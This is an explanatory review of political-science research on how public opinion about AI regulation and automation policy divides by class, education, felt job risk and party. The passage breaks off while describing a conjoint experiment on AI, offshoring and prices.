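# Public opinion on AI regulation: social divides and the prospect of political polarisation

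## What does it mean for an issue to divide the public?

Public opinion on AI regulation is what people think governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI), such as making companies test powerful systems before selling them or protecting workers whose jobs the technology threatens. Newspapers usually report the percentage of people who favour such a rule, but political scientists care at least as much about who those people are. A rule that graduates want and factory workers reject, or that one party's voters want and another's reject, fares differently from a rule with the same support spread evenly.

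### Cleavages

The deepest kind of division is called a cleavage. In *Cleavages, social and political*, Bartolini (2011) uses the term for divisions in which people's place in society, beliefs and political behaviour are closely linked, and attributes their persistence to that link.

Norway in the 1950s was a clear example of a public divided by class. Every member of the Labour party had to join a union affiliated with the national federation, or start one at work if none existed, and the labour movement around the party had thirty-nine newspapers. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against the classic cleavages*, calculate that manual workers made up 44.9% of the population in 1957 and 63.4% of Labour's voters. People's work, outlook and vote were closely linked, and people often inherited all three from their parents.

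Few parties today have a hinterland like that, and scholars disagree about whether a cleavage can exist without one. Hooghe and Marks think it can. They keep only the core of the idea, a lasting link between a social group and a party, and measure it by subtracting the group's share of the whole electorate (S) from its share of the party's voters (C). C equals S × A ÷ V, where A is the proportion of the group that votes for the party and V is the party's share of all votes. In 1957, workers were 74.8% of the German Social Democrats' voters and 47.4% of the electorate, so the index stood at 27.4 points. By 2020 it had fallen to 1.9. Workers can make up most of a party's voters even when most workers vote for other parties, since only about a third of German workers voted Social Democrat in 1957.

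*Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, by Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues, argues that a cleavage requires group identities, not only a count of people on each side. Members need a sense of "people like us" set against some other group, because this identity connects a person's job or schooling to a party. On this view, a leader can rally a coalition only as far as its members already share some idea of who they are. Other scholars think leaders have much more freedom, and see modern voters as loosely attached people whom a skilful politician can win over with almost any issue.

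On either account, AI regulation is too young to be a cleavage. It could, however, attach itself to a cleavage that already exists.

### Disagreement, polarisation, politicisation and salience

An issue can divide people in several easily confused ways without becoming a cleavage. Suppose two countries each have two parties of equal size, and a poll in each finds 70% support for a new AI law.

| | Party A's supporters | Party B's supporters | Everyone | Party gap |
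|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Country 2 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |

The level of disagreement within the public is the same in both countries, with seven people in ten on one side and three on the other. Polarisation, in the sense of groups' opinions moving apart, is a different quantity. Country 1 has no party gap, while Country 2 has a gap of 40 points. If Country 1 turned into Country 2 over five years, a newspaper could truthfully report that overall support was steady, even though the parties had moved 40 points apart. A public that splits 50/50 disagrees as much as possible, but it has no party polarisation if each party's supporters also split 50/50.

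In *Partisans without constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) point out that researchers commonly measured polarisation by how widely answers to a question were spread. By this measure, Americans' attitudes had become no more varied over two or three decades, but Baldassarri and Gelman found that the electorate had become more partisan.

An issue is politicised when parties and leaders take it up and compete over it. This can happen while their voters still agree with one another, and voters can also differ for years over an issue that no party raises.

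Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties, is designed to measure salience separately from opinion. *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2017* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2018) documents the 2017 round, in which 228 experts scored 132 parties. On European integration, they gave each party separate scores for its position, how prominent the subject was in its public stance, and how much the party disagreed internally. A party could therefore be rated as strongly in favour of integration even if it never mentioned the subject.

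Voters can broadly agree on a policy but divide over how much priority it deserves. Earlier research had found that some 75–85% of West Europeans wanted more spending on higher education, childcare and job training. In *Class and social policy in the knowledge economy*, Häusermann, Pinggera and colleagues asked 12,129 people in eight West European countries how important such policies were compared with others. Middle-class respondents gave them consistently higher priority than working-class respondents did, a divide that a for-or-against question would have missed.

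### The two dimensions

Political scientists usually place voters on two scales. The economic scale runs from the left, which favours redistribution and an active state, to the right, which favours free markets, low taxes and light regulation. The libertarian-authoritarian scale runs from people who value personal freedom and diversity to people who value order, tradition and authority.

*Measuring Left-Right and Libertarian-Authoritarian Values in the British Electorate* (Evans, Heath and Lalljee, 1996) reports the 1980s work behind the British version of these scales. Nearly all respondents could place themselves from left to right, but 39 out of 216 admitted that they did not know what "left" meant, and some thought "right" meant moderate. The researchers therefore asked people whether they agreed with concrete statements, rather than how left-wing they were. The answers formed two separate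 clusters, one about equality and one about personal freedom, and people's scores were stable over a year (the correlations were 0.79 and 0.82).

The British Social Attitudes survey still uses most of those statements. Carabat, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *BSA 43*, list five for the economic scale, including that government should redistribute income and that there is one law for the rich and one for the poor. The six on the libertarian-authoritarian scale include that schools should teach children to obey authority and that the death penalty is right for some crimes. Each answer scores from 1 (most left-wing or most libertarian) to 5 (most right-wing or most authoritarian), and a person's position on each scale is the average of their answers. An imaginary lorry driver who agrees strongly with three of the economic statements and agrees with the other two would score (1+1+1+2+2) ÷ 5 =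 1.4, well to the left. If she also agrees with all six of the other statements, she scores 4 on that scale, well towards the authoritarian end. A person's score on one scale does not determine their score on the other, so the survey needs both to describe voters like her.

In this literature, "libertarian" means socially liberal. NatCen's *Generational change or different times?* (2024) describes libertarians as people more likely to believe that others should decide for themselves how to live. Such a person may want high taxes and strict control of business. In American conversation, the word means someone who wants small government and free markets, and it often describes technology investors who oppose AI rules. An investor who opposes these rules because they think regulation is bad for growth is taking a right-wing position on the economic dimension, but may be anywhere on the libertarian-authoritarian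 one.

Researchers who study parties often call the libertarian-authoritarian dimension GAL-TAN, which stands for green, alternative and libertarian versus traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. This label is broader because it also covers the environment and the nation. Green parties sit at the GAL end and radical right parties at the TAN end.

### How graduates and workers came apart

Education now sorts people along this dimension, which it did not always do. *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021) draws on surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020. In the 1950s and 1960s, people with little schooling and people with low incomes both leaned towards the parties of the left. Richer voters still lean right, but graduates now lean left. This change tracks the parties' positions on sociocultural questions.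 In the 1960s, those positions were uncorrelated with how heavily a party's vote drew on graduates, but by the 2010s the correlation was nearly 0.5.

Hooghe and Marks find the same movement most sharply in the newer parties. Across eight West European countries, the gap between GAL and TAN parties in how far they over-represent the higher educated grew from 10.1 points in 1975 to 41.0 in 2020. They attribute this first to the growth of the knowledge economy, which expanded the universities and created a large class of graduates, many of them in teaching, care and culture, who tended towards liberal views on gender, diversity and the environment. Over the same decades, workers without degrees lost status and became more exposed to automation, offshoring and competition for jobs and housing. Many of them moved towards parties that stood for order, tradition and the nation. Most people either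 get a degree when young or never get one, so it is hard for an individual to cross the divide.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is cultural. Schacht-Picozzi (2025), in *The Decline of Social Democratic Parties*, compared eight ways of classifying economic policy and found that one contrast in particular matters to less-educated voters, who favour direct intervention in the market, such as trade barriers and job guarantees, over redistributing income afterwards through taxes and spending. On this reading, social democratic parties lost these voters partly because they moved from the first kind of policy to the second. The result depends on leaving support for trade unions out of the first category, which is debatable. Still, Gethin and colleagues concede that their sociocultural axis includes a good deal of economic conflict, for instance over migration and the environment. A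 gap between graduates and non-graduates therefore suggests that an issue has become cultural but does not prove it.

### Jobs policy and frontier rules

When an insurance company is about to hand a claims handler's work to software, a government could help her in three different ways. It could pay for a year's training as a nurse. This is *social investment*, policy that builds people's capacity to earn, though the gains are distant and somewhat uncertain. It could pay her unemployment benefit, which is *compensation*, money now in place of the lost wage (Häusermann and colleagues call this "consumption"). Or it could forbid insurers to replace claims handlers with software, or tax them heavily for doing so. This is *protectionism*, the only one of the three that tries to stop the change itself. The word usually refers to tariffs and import quotas, but it fits any policy that slows, taxes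 or bans a change in order to save jobs.

*Frontier AI regulation* means rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as safety tests before release, licences for developers, a requirement that operators be able to shut a system down, or limits on building more powerful models. These rules respond to the worry that such a model might do great harm whoever uses it, or even with no one controlling it. By contrast, rules on particular uses of AI, such as how police may use face recognition or how banks may use algorithms to refuse loans, apply whether the software is advanced or crude.

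These categories overlap a little. A limit on developing stronger models would also slow automation, so the claims handler might support it to protect her job, while her neighbour supports it for fear of a catastrophe. Survey questions only about "regulating AI" cannot show these different reasons.

### Welfare issue, cultural issue, or neither

AI regulation could divide people as welfare does, as a cultural issue such as immigration does, or in neither way. If it divides them like welfare, support should rise as income falls, and people on the economic left should want more regulation than people on the right. If it divides them like immigration, the gaps should be between graduates and non-graduates and between libertarians and authoritarians. If it does neither, those gaps will be small, or their direction will vary from rule to rule.

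Hooghe and Marks argue that cleavages grow out of shocks with lasting effects on the life chances of particular groups. Automation could be such a shock, because it harms some occupations and spares others. A disaster caused by a frontier model would not obviously affect graduates and warehouse workers differently, so there is less reason to expect existing social groups to unite for or against rules on frontier models.

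But the political divides an issue is tied to can change. In the Chapel Hill data, parties' positions on European integration used to have some connection with their economic positions. In *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) find that this connection had almost disappeared by 2024, while the correlation between positions on integration and on immigration had risen from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.53. An issue with a large economic side had become tied to nation and identity. The same could happen to AI if politicians present it as a question of morality, nation or way of life, which is called *sociocultural framing*.

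Whether opinion splits along party lines affects whether a safety law can pass. Most bills in the United States Senate need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster, which usually means votes from both parties. In Country 1, a legislator from either party can back the AI law with the support of most of her own supporters, but in Country 2, a Party B legislator who backs it annoys half of hers.

Division along party lines affects even more whether a law lasts. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. A testing regime for frontier AI models would work badly if each new administration reversed it, because it needs experienced staff and companies that expect the rules to survive the next election.

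Consensus, however, may not lead to legislation. If 70% of each party's supporters want a law but few choose how to vote because of it, legislators can ignore them without losing many votes, and a well-organised industry may be the only group lobbying on the issue. Polarisation at least gives one party a reason to make the law a top priority. A parliamentary majority may then be enough to pass it, though the other party may repeal it after winning power.

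## Who wants governments to train workers, and who wants them to hold technology back?

Political scientists were asking the public about robots and workplace software long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their surveys, with data from 2002 to 2021, show who wanted governments to retrain workers, who wanted them to give workers financial support, and who wanted them to slow the technology down. Broadly, comfortable people leaned towards training, while worried people leaned towards financial support or a slower pace. Most differences between these groups were small, though, and the studies disagree about what worried workers wanted most.

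### The class gap over social investment

The clearest evidence on class comes from a survey of eight countries in the winter of 2018–19, in which Häusermann and colleagues found a gap in priorities between the classes. The survey covered the welfare state in general, not technology. Between 80% and 95% of each class supported expanding pensions, childcare and education, although 80% of the sample also thought that taxes had reached their limit.

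The researchers asked each respondent to show their priorities by dividing 100 points among six areas: old-age pensions, childcare, higher education, unemployment benefits, services that help people back into work, and services that help immigrants integrate. Fewer than 2% spread the points evenly. In a separate question, the researchers made the trade-off explicit by asking whether it would be acceptable to provide more childcare places by cutting child benefit.

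Class is based on occupation here. Production workers, service workers and office clerks count as working class, while managers, technical specialists and professionals in fields like teaching count as middle class. Middle-class respondents gave more points than working-class respondents to childcare and higher education and fewer to pensions, with average differences of one to four points.

These class gaps are small. The standard deviation of the allocations (a measure of how widely individuals differ) was between 12 and 20 points, so the two classes overlap almost entirely. If the points roughly follow a bell curve, a random middle-class respondent would give more to one of these areas than a random working-class respondent only 51 to 59 times in 100. Häusermann and colleagues reply that class gaps over immigration and European integration, which parties clearly compete over, are no larger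 in their data. A gap of a few points can matter if parties organise around it, though we can't tell from the survey whether they will.

Häusermann and colleagues think the middle class cares more about social investment mainly because it is more optimistic. An investment is worth more to people who expect to benefit from it later, so the researchers asked respondents to rate their chances of good, stable employment until retirement. Differences in these ratings accounted for 43% of the class gap over childcare, but only 13% of the gap over higher education. Differences in cultural values accounted for about as much of the higher education gap (11%), and most of that gap remained unexplained. The childcare gap was also under one point in this part of the analysis, so the 43% is a share of a small difference.

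Nursery places and universities are also not what a fifty-year-old claims handler needs. Researchers have to identify the people whose work technology threatens before they can learn what those people want.

### What workers at risk want

Researchers can estimate a person's automation risk from their occupation, using a score for how routine the tasks are or a forecast of what machines will soon be able to do. They can also ask workers how likely they think they are to lose their job to technology.

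In *Automation and the welfare state*, Thewissen and Rueda (2019) used the first approach with survey data from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. People in routine jobs were more likely to want redistribution, especially those on higher incomes, who have more to lose.

The 2016 European Social Survey asked people in 21 countries to imagine a fixed sum for tackling unemployment and say whether the government should spend more of it on education and training for the unemployed, even if this meant lower unemployment benefit. Workers whose jobs consist largely of automatable tasks were less willing to accept this trade-off. An increase of one standard deviation in their estimated risk went with 4 points less support for training. It also went with 2.4 points more support for government action to reduce income differences, although income and left-right position were associated with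 much larger differences on that question (9.8 and 17.5 points). The training result is less robust than the one on income differences, because it disappears when researchers estimate the risk to whole occupations instead of to the tasks within them.

Technology entrepreneurs have promoted a different remedy, a universal basic income that the state pays to everyone, working or not. In a study of 21 countries, *Automation and the future of the welfare state*, Dermont and Weisstanner (2020) found no link between workers' risk of automation and their support for a basic income.

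All of these questions were about the welfare state in general. Busemeyer and Tober (2023), in *Dealing with Technological Change*, asked about technology directly, using questions they wrote for the 2020 round of Risks that Matter. This survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, reached 24,676 people in 24 countries. Respondents imagined that their government had set up a special fund to deal with digitalisation and technological change, and divided 100 units of it among five policies.

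Busemeyer and Tober measured felt risk by combining three questions, which asked people how likely they thought they were, in the next five years, to be replaced by a robot or software, to be replaced by someone working through an internet platform, and to lose their job because their technological skills weren't good enough. The last column of the table shows roughly how the division of the fund differed between the workers who felt safest and those who felt most at risk.

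| Policy | Average units | Change from lowest to highest felt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Education and training for young people | 22.2 | about −3 |
| Retraining for working-age people | 20.8 | about −3 |
| More generous unemployment benefits and services | 18.3 | about +3 |
| Universal basic income | 21.8 | about +1 |
| Subsidies to the hardest-hit firms | 17.0 | about +2 |

Workers who felt at risk moved about six units out of every hundred from social investment to compensation and subsidies, but they still gave substantial amounts to training. The European Social Survey shows a similarly modest shift in the same direction.

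### Quick relief or slow gains

Policy experts commonly recommend education and retraining as the answer to automation, but the people they most want to help are the least enthusiastic about these policies.

Busemeyer and Tober give two reasons why preferring benefits to training may be quite sensible. Benefits replace lost wages immediately, which training does not. They are also fairly certain, whereas retraining might lead to a better job or to none, and psychologists have long found that people tend to prefer a smaller sure gain to a larger uncertain one. Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, add that employers may see participation in a training scheme as a bad sign.

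The argument fits the answers, but the fund question didn't measure how patient people were or how they felt about risk. Distrust of the government would produce much the same pattern, because someone who doubts that it will run decent courses would rather have the cash, however patient they are.

Workers who feel at risk don't seem to mind training, but they want other things more and prioritise those when money is limited. The OECD survey also asked people to rate each policy separately, with no fixed budget. Busemeyer and colleagues found that, between the lowest and highest levels of felt risk, support for compensation and protection rose by about half a standard deviation, while support for investment fell by only about a tenth of one. When they looked at policies individually, felt risk made little difference to support for education or retraining.

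Generous unemployment benefits seem to make people who feel safe keener on retraining, but not those who feel most at risk. In countries with meagre benefits, respondents who felt safe gave about 4 more units to benefits and 3 fewer to retraining than their counterparts in generous countries. Busemeyer and Tober suggest that retraining is something of a luxury, which people turn to once basic insurance is in place. Among workers who felt most at risk, there was almost no difference between the two groups of countries.

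### Slowing technology down

Respondents who wanted to stop robots could not say so in the OECD fund question, since all five options involved spending money. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed workers in Spain and distinguished compensation from protectionism, which could mean regulating workplace technology, taxing robots or requiring workers' approval before a firm introduces new machines.

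Most Spanish workers thought new technology at work was a good thing, and few supported slowing it down. The minority who were worried did want to slow it down, but they did not want noticeably more compensation than other workers did.

Worried workers may differ from others in ways that could explain this, such as being gloomier in general. Gallego and colleagues therefore added an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to think about technological change at work, think about other job worries, or receive no prompt. The experiment also suggested that thinking about technological change increases support for slowing it, and gave little sign that it increases demand for compensation.

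*Stop tech?* used a Spanish panel survey from 2018 and 2021 to test support for more concrete measures, including regulation of workplace technology, taxes on technology firms and a role for trade unions in company decisions about technology. Workers at higher risk from automation were more in favour of preventing or slowing it within firms, but again they were no more in favour of redistribution than others.

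Gallego and colleagues draw on research about trade to argue that people may prefer protection to compensation, even where protection costs society more, because compensation doesn't replace everything a job provides. A benefit cheque replaces part of a claims handler's wage, but not her colleagues, her skill at the work or the standing that comes with having a job.

But the Spanish results are hard to reconcile with the OECD ones, in which workers at risk clearly did want compensation. The options offered may explain part of the difference. If people mainly want to keep their jobs and that isn't an option, they may choose better unemployment benefits as the closest alternative. This can't be the full explanation, because respondents to the OECD survey also separately rated a tax on robots or technology companies and a limit on working hours to share out the remaining work. Workers who felt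 at risk supported both, as well as higher benefits and a basic income. Answers to these four questions were so closely correlated that Busemeyer and colleagues treated them as a single attitude.

The robot tax is also hard to classify. It slows automation by making it more expensive, and it raises money that a government could spend on benefits, so people might support it for either reason.

Differences in how the studies defined worry may matter more. The OECD asked about losing one's own job within five years, and people who expect that have an obvious use for unemployment benefit. Gallego and colleagues studied concern about the effects of technology in the workplace, which people can feel without expecting to lose their jobs. Spain may also be an exception, which the average across the OECD survey's 24 countries, Spain included, could easily hide. For now, the finding that people at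 risk want compensation is supported in more countries, but there is better experimental evidence that they want to slow technology down.

### Why politicians blame imports

Populists have won support by promising protection against foreign goods, but they have said little about protection against machines. By April 2020, Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, but "automation", "robot" or "technology" in only 29. Economists generally think automation has disrupted more jobs than trade has. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) try to explain this mismatch in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*.

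Their explanation starts with economic nationalists, who want their country to be self-sufficient so that foreigners have no hold over it. American economic nationalists object to imported cars because they eliminate American jobs and make the country dependent on others. American-made robots also eliminate jobs, but they make the country stronger, and restricting them would hurt an industry in which the United States leads. Economic nationalists therefore agree about imports but are torn about automation, so a politician who wants their votes does better to talk about imports.

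Chaudoin and Mangini tested the reasoning with a survey experiment in the United States. Participants read a realistic news article about layoffs at a car plant, in one of four versions:

- Technology from an American firm replaced the workers.
- Technology from a foreign firm replaced them.
- The jobs moved abroad.
- The jobs moved to another American state.

They then said how much they supported redistribution, such as unemployment benefits, and how much they supported a measure against the cause itself, such as a tariff or limits on automation.

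Workers lost their jobs in all four versions, but participants' preferred remedy depended on whether the cause was foreign. When American technology was to blame, participants put more weight on redistribution, relative to stopping the change, than when the jobs went abroad. They shifted back towards stopping the change when the technology was foreign, and towards redistribution when the jobs moved to another American state. These last two results suggest that the first difference didn't arise just because people think about machines and workers differently.

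This is good evidence that foreignness matters. The split among economic nationalists is a prediction of the theory, and the shift in average answers supports it only indirectly. Other researchers have a simpler explanation, that workers don't recognise automation as the cause of their troubles and mistakenly blame trade. Chaudoin and Mangini doubt this, since people tend to know a good deal about what is happening to their own jobs. But both explanations may be right, because some voters may be confused while others are torn.

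Americans in the experiment leaned towards redistribution when a domestic machine took the jobs, while worried workers in the Spanish studies did not, but these results don't necessarily conflict. Chaudoin and Mangini compared the public's reactions to different causes of job loss, whereas Gallego and colleagues compared worried workers with others. The theory would also predict some difference between the countries, because Spain is not a leading producer of automation technology and a Spanish nationalist therefore has less reason to spare it.

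Chaudoin and Mangini therefore predict that if Chinese firms begin to supply the machines that replace American workers, economic nationalists will become more willing to limit automation in general, including automation that uses American-made machines.

### Graduates who feel at risk

Many graduates are anxious about losing their jobs to technology, which complicates the divide the studies so far might suggest between confident graduates who want training and anxious workers who want protection. In the OECD survey, 32% of people with a university education thought it likely that a robot or software would replace them within five years, compared with 38% of people without one. Income didn't separate people neatly either. Even in the least worried tenth of the income distribution, which was the seventh and not the richest, about 30% feared losing their job to technology.

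Busemeyer and colleagues found that graduates were normally less supportive of compensation and protection than other people, but that the difference shrank as people felt more at risk and practically disappeared among those who felt most at risk. The same was true of high earners and of people who use computers at work all day.

Kurer and Häusermann (2022), in *Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation*, found much the same among the 6,960 employed people in the eight-country survey. Highly skilled workers who felt threatened wanted better unemployment benefits, if anything slightly more than low-skilled ones did. They were hardly any keener on education, although Kurer and Häusermann had expected educated workers to respond to the threat by wanting to upgrade their skills.

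Busemeyer and colleagues conclude that technological risk could create a new cleavage between winners and losers, but could also unite people across classes in a coalition. The coalition seems easier to imagine. A worried accountant and a worried warehouse worker may want the same benefits, but they didn't go to the same schools, don't belong to the same union and probably don't think of each other as "people like us". Fear of losing a job can also come and go, unlike a university degree.

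### Who is really at risk?

Much depends on whether researchers or the workers themselves consider a job "at risk". Kurer and Häusermann asked respondents how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that a robot, new technology, smart software or artificial intelligence would take over their job within ten years. The average answer was 23%, and half of the respondents said 10% or less. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, forecast that automation could eliminate 47% of current jobs within twenty years.

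Workers' own sense of their risk is only moderately correlated with the estimated risk. Machine assemblers put their risk at 47% on average and customer service clerks at 38%, which is consistent with research on routine jobs. Many other office workers, and cleaners, were far less worried than Frey and Osborne's estimates would justify, while managers and professionals were more worried. The workers may have been right, since machines usually take over only some of the tasks in a job.

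The way risk is measured affects which policies at-risk people appear to support, as well as how many people count as at risk. In Kurer and Häusermann's data, both felt and estimated risk were linked to support for unemployment benefits, but only estimated risk was also linked to support for higher pensions. When Busemeyer and Tober replaced felt risk with a score for how routine the respondent's type of work was, most effects were smaller and the link with subsidies to firms disappeared. The score distinguished only broad groups of occupations, so poor measurement probably explains some of the weakening.

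Felt risk is probably a better predictor than estimated risk of how the public will react to a new technology. A campaigner can more easily win over a worried manager whose job is safe than a cheerful clerk whose job is about to go. Estimated risk may be more useful for predicting who will become worried next.

### The resemblance to radical-right voters

Kurer and Häusermann noticed that workers at risk have roughly the same welfare preferences as voters for right-wing populist parties. Both groups clearly prefer benefits to training and other social investment. The evidence about populist voters comes from other studies, but the similarity fits with work cited by Gallego and colleagues, which found that workers vulnerable to automation were more likely to vote for radical right parties in Europe and to have shifted towards Trump in the United States.

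In 2018, though, fear of automation showed little sign of bringing people into politics. Workers who felt at risk were slightly less likely to have voted in the last general election, mainly because of lower turnout among those with low or middling skills. Kurer and Häusermann estimate that only 10–15% of their sample saw a reasonably high probability of losing their job to automation within ten years. They expected that if the fear spread, right-wing populists would win these voters over more easily than progressive parties whose main offer is education and training.

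That may be right, but it assumes the left will keep making that offer. Higher unemployment benefits are a familiar idea to social democrats. If Chaudoin and Mangini are correct, the radical right also has a problem, because some of its nationalist supporters would dislike limits on a successful domestic technology industry.

### The pattern to look for in opinion on AI

The table lists the differences that should reappear if people respond to AI as they did to earlier technology. The scales differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

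| Group | What it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Middle class, compared with working class | Social investment | 1–4 points out of 100 (Häusermann and colleagues) |
| Highest incomes, compared with lowest | Social investment; less compensation and protection | 0.72 standard deviations more; 1.13 less (Busemeyer and colleagues) |
| Graduates, compared with non-graduates | Social investment; less compensation and protection | 0.16 standard deviations more; 0.10 less (Busemeyer and colleagues) |
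| Workers who feel most at risk, compared with those who feel safest | Unemployment benefits | About 3 units out of 100 (Busemeyer and Tober) |
| Spanish workers worried about technology | Slower technological change | A minority view, but a consistent one (Gallego and colleagues) |
| American economic nationalists | Limits on imports; divided over limits on automation | A prediction from theory (Chaudoin and Mangini) |

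The gap between rich and poor is much wider than the gap between graduates and everyone else. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of income, because it sets the very poorest respondents against the very richest, while education is split only by whether people have a degree. Even so, these look like the divisions of a welfare issue. If jobs policy for AI were becoming a cultural issue instead, the education gap should be the one that grows.

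However, the education gap over compensation and protection should shrink if more graduates come to fear for their jobs. AI can do much of the work that graduates do, and graduates who fear for their jobs have so far wanted the same protection as anyone else.

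## Do the same groups divide over AI and jobs?

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues note that earlier waves of technology mainly exposed middle- and low-skilled occupations. But a language model can draft a contract, summarise a case file or write a program, which puts lawyers, accountants and programmers in much the same position as the claims handler.

The places most at risk are also different. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by the Tufts University research group Digital Planet, estimates that Silicon Valley faces the highest job displacement of any large American metropolitan area, and places university towns such as Ann Arbor and Ithaca among the 25 riskiest cities. It also estimates that 38% of American workers are safe from AI, and that these workers have the lowest-paid jobs.

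The risk AI now poses to graduates' jobs would move them towards supporting compensation and a slower pace of change only if they felt at risk. In 2023, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that workers in the industries most exposed to AI were less concerned than others about its effect on them personally. In a 2026 poll by Ipsos and the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder*, about 40% of workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better and easier, more than twice the share among workers earning under $50,000. Only one in five people with a high school education or less expected an improvement.

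People in different kinds of job differ much less over what AI will do to the whole economy than over what it will do to their own work. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* reports polling in which 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers think AI will reduce the number of available jobs. Professionals share this pessimism, but many expect to be fine themselves. Studies that measure only people's fear for their own jobs will miss the pessimism the groups share. The largest North American project on the subject began instead with what people think AI will do to everyone.

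### Four sets of beliefs about AI

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) used a November 2023 YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They argue that politicians' chances of exploiting AI depend on the public's "causal beliefs", meaning people's theories of who wins and who loses from the technology. Someone who thinks AI will make workers more productive and goods cheaper has no grievance for a politician to take up.

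The team therefore asked about specific effects: whether AI would complement or replace human workers, whether it would raise or lower wages, whether firms would hire more or fewer people, and what would happen to prices.

Borwein and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into types by the pattern of their answers. The method assumes that the population contains a few hidden types, and that each type has its own probability for each answer. A computer then searches for the type sizes and answer probabilities that best reproduce the combinations of answers people gave. Adding the answers up into a single score for optimism would be simplest, but a person can consistently expect both cheaper phones and lower wages, and a single score would not distinguish her from someone who has no idea about either.

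Suppose there were only two types, pessimists and optimists, equal in size. Among pessimists, 80% say AI will replace workers and 70% say wages will fall. Among optimists, the figures are 20% and 30%. The method treats the answers as independent within a type, so 56% of pessimists (0.8 × 0.7) and 6% of optimists (0.2 × 0.3) give both answers. A respondent who gives both has a 90% probability of being a pessimist, or 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06). For a respondent who expects replacement but not lower wages, the probability is 63%. This makes it harder to assign people with mixed views to a type. Researchers also have to choose the number of types and their names.

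Borwein and colleagues settled on four:

- *Substituters* think AI will replace workers, and tend to expect lower wages and more inequality.
- *Complementers* think it will make workers more capable and help the economy grow.
- *Skeptics* doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- *Uncertains* don't know.

*Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) found slightly more Substituters than Complementers, the two groups with a clear theory. The definition of a Skeptic is less settled. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes Skeptics as highly doubtful about AI's effects, whereas the summary of Magistro's follow-up project in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as lacking decisive views. The difference matters politically because a politician's warnings about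 mass unemployment might persuade someone with no firm view, but probably not someone who thinks AI is overhyped.

The two groups with clear theories favoured different policies. Substituters were more likely to support policies that delay job loss, such as taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers leaned towards policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining, education and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and has to take a lower-paid one.

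They also voted differently. In the United States, Substituters were more likely to side with the Republicans and Complementers with the Democrats. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit existing divisions.

The link between beliefs about AI and policy preferences is strong enough to take seriously, but a single survey can't show which came first. A voter who has wanted less immigration for twenty years has an obvious reason to agree when she hears that AI threatens jobs, so her view of AI may result from her politics. If so, the four types partly reflect how Americans and Canadians already felt about markets, foreigners and the state.

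### Is "delay or adapt" the old divide?

At first sight, adapting and delaying look like new names for social investment and protectionism. Three of the policies don't fit so neatly.

In the OECD survey, people who wanted compensation, such as wage insurance and other social insurance, tended to want protection too. When Americans and Canadians think about AI, those who favour compensation tend to favour training instead of protection, and the optimists are the ones who want compensation.

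This may be because the two projects sorted people differently. The OECD researchers measured people's fear for their own jobs. Complementers, by contrast, mostly expect AI to help workers, and they can favour insurance for the few who lose out without expecting to need it themselves. Party probably matters too. Democrats tend to support social spending whatever the reason for it, so a type with many Democrats will also support it.

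Immigration limits fit even less well, because they don't delay automation. *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), which the same team wrote for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, argues that they would speed it up, because employers have more reason to buy machines when labour is scarcer and more expensive. The limits appeal because a government that can't protect people from robots can at least protect them from foreign competitors. The article cites research by the political scientist Nicole Wu, who found that Republicans became markedly more hostile to immigrants when told that robots threatened jobs, while Democrats turned against trade. Chaudoin and Mangini's economic nationalists are similar in that they object to imports but hesitate over American machines.

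People can favour both less immigration and more automation. The Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec, has proposed automating jobs that immigrants would otherwise do. Its supporters would count as restrictive on immigration, one of the "delay" policies, but permissive on the others.

Support for regulation is also ambiguous. Substituters are the keenest on heavy regulation of AI, which suggests a wish to hold the technology back. But when people were asked how governments should respond to job losses from AI, regulation was the second most popular answer and had support across the political spectrum. Many respondents may have been thinking of rules against unfair or dangerous uses. The *Foreign Affairs* article recommends regulation of this kind, including human oversight of high-stakes decisions and liability for harm, alongside retraining and social insurance. A Complementer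 could support all of these measures without wanting to protect jobs from automation.

The new divide resembles the old one at its two ends, which are still training and automation taxes. The policies in between have changed order, and one of the most divisive concerns immigration, a long-standing dispute.

### When AI brings lower prices

A tax on automation may raise prices for shoppers, but questions about jobs leave this out. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues studied how people weigh jobs against prices, again with about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposal to estimate how much each one matters.

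The team wrote 81 scenarios in which either AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) changed prices and employment. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones and eliminated a quarter of factory jobs, while data science jobs grew by a quarter. In another, prices and factory employment stayed the same and a quarter of customer service jobs disappeared. Each respondent saw four scenarios, all about AI or all about offshoring.

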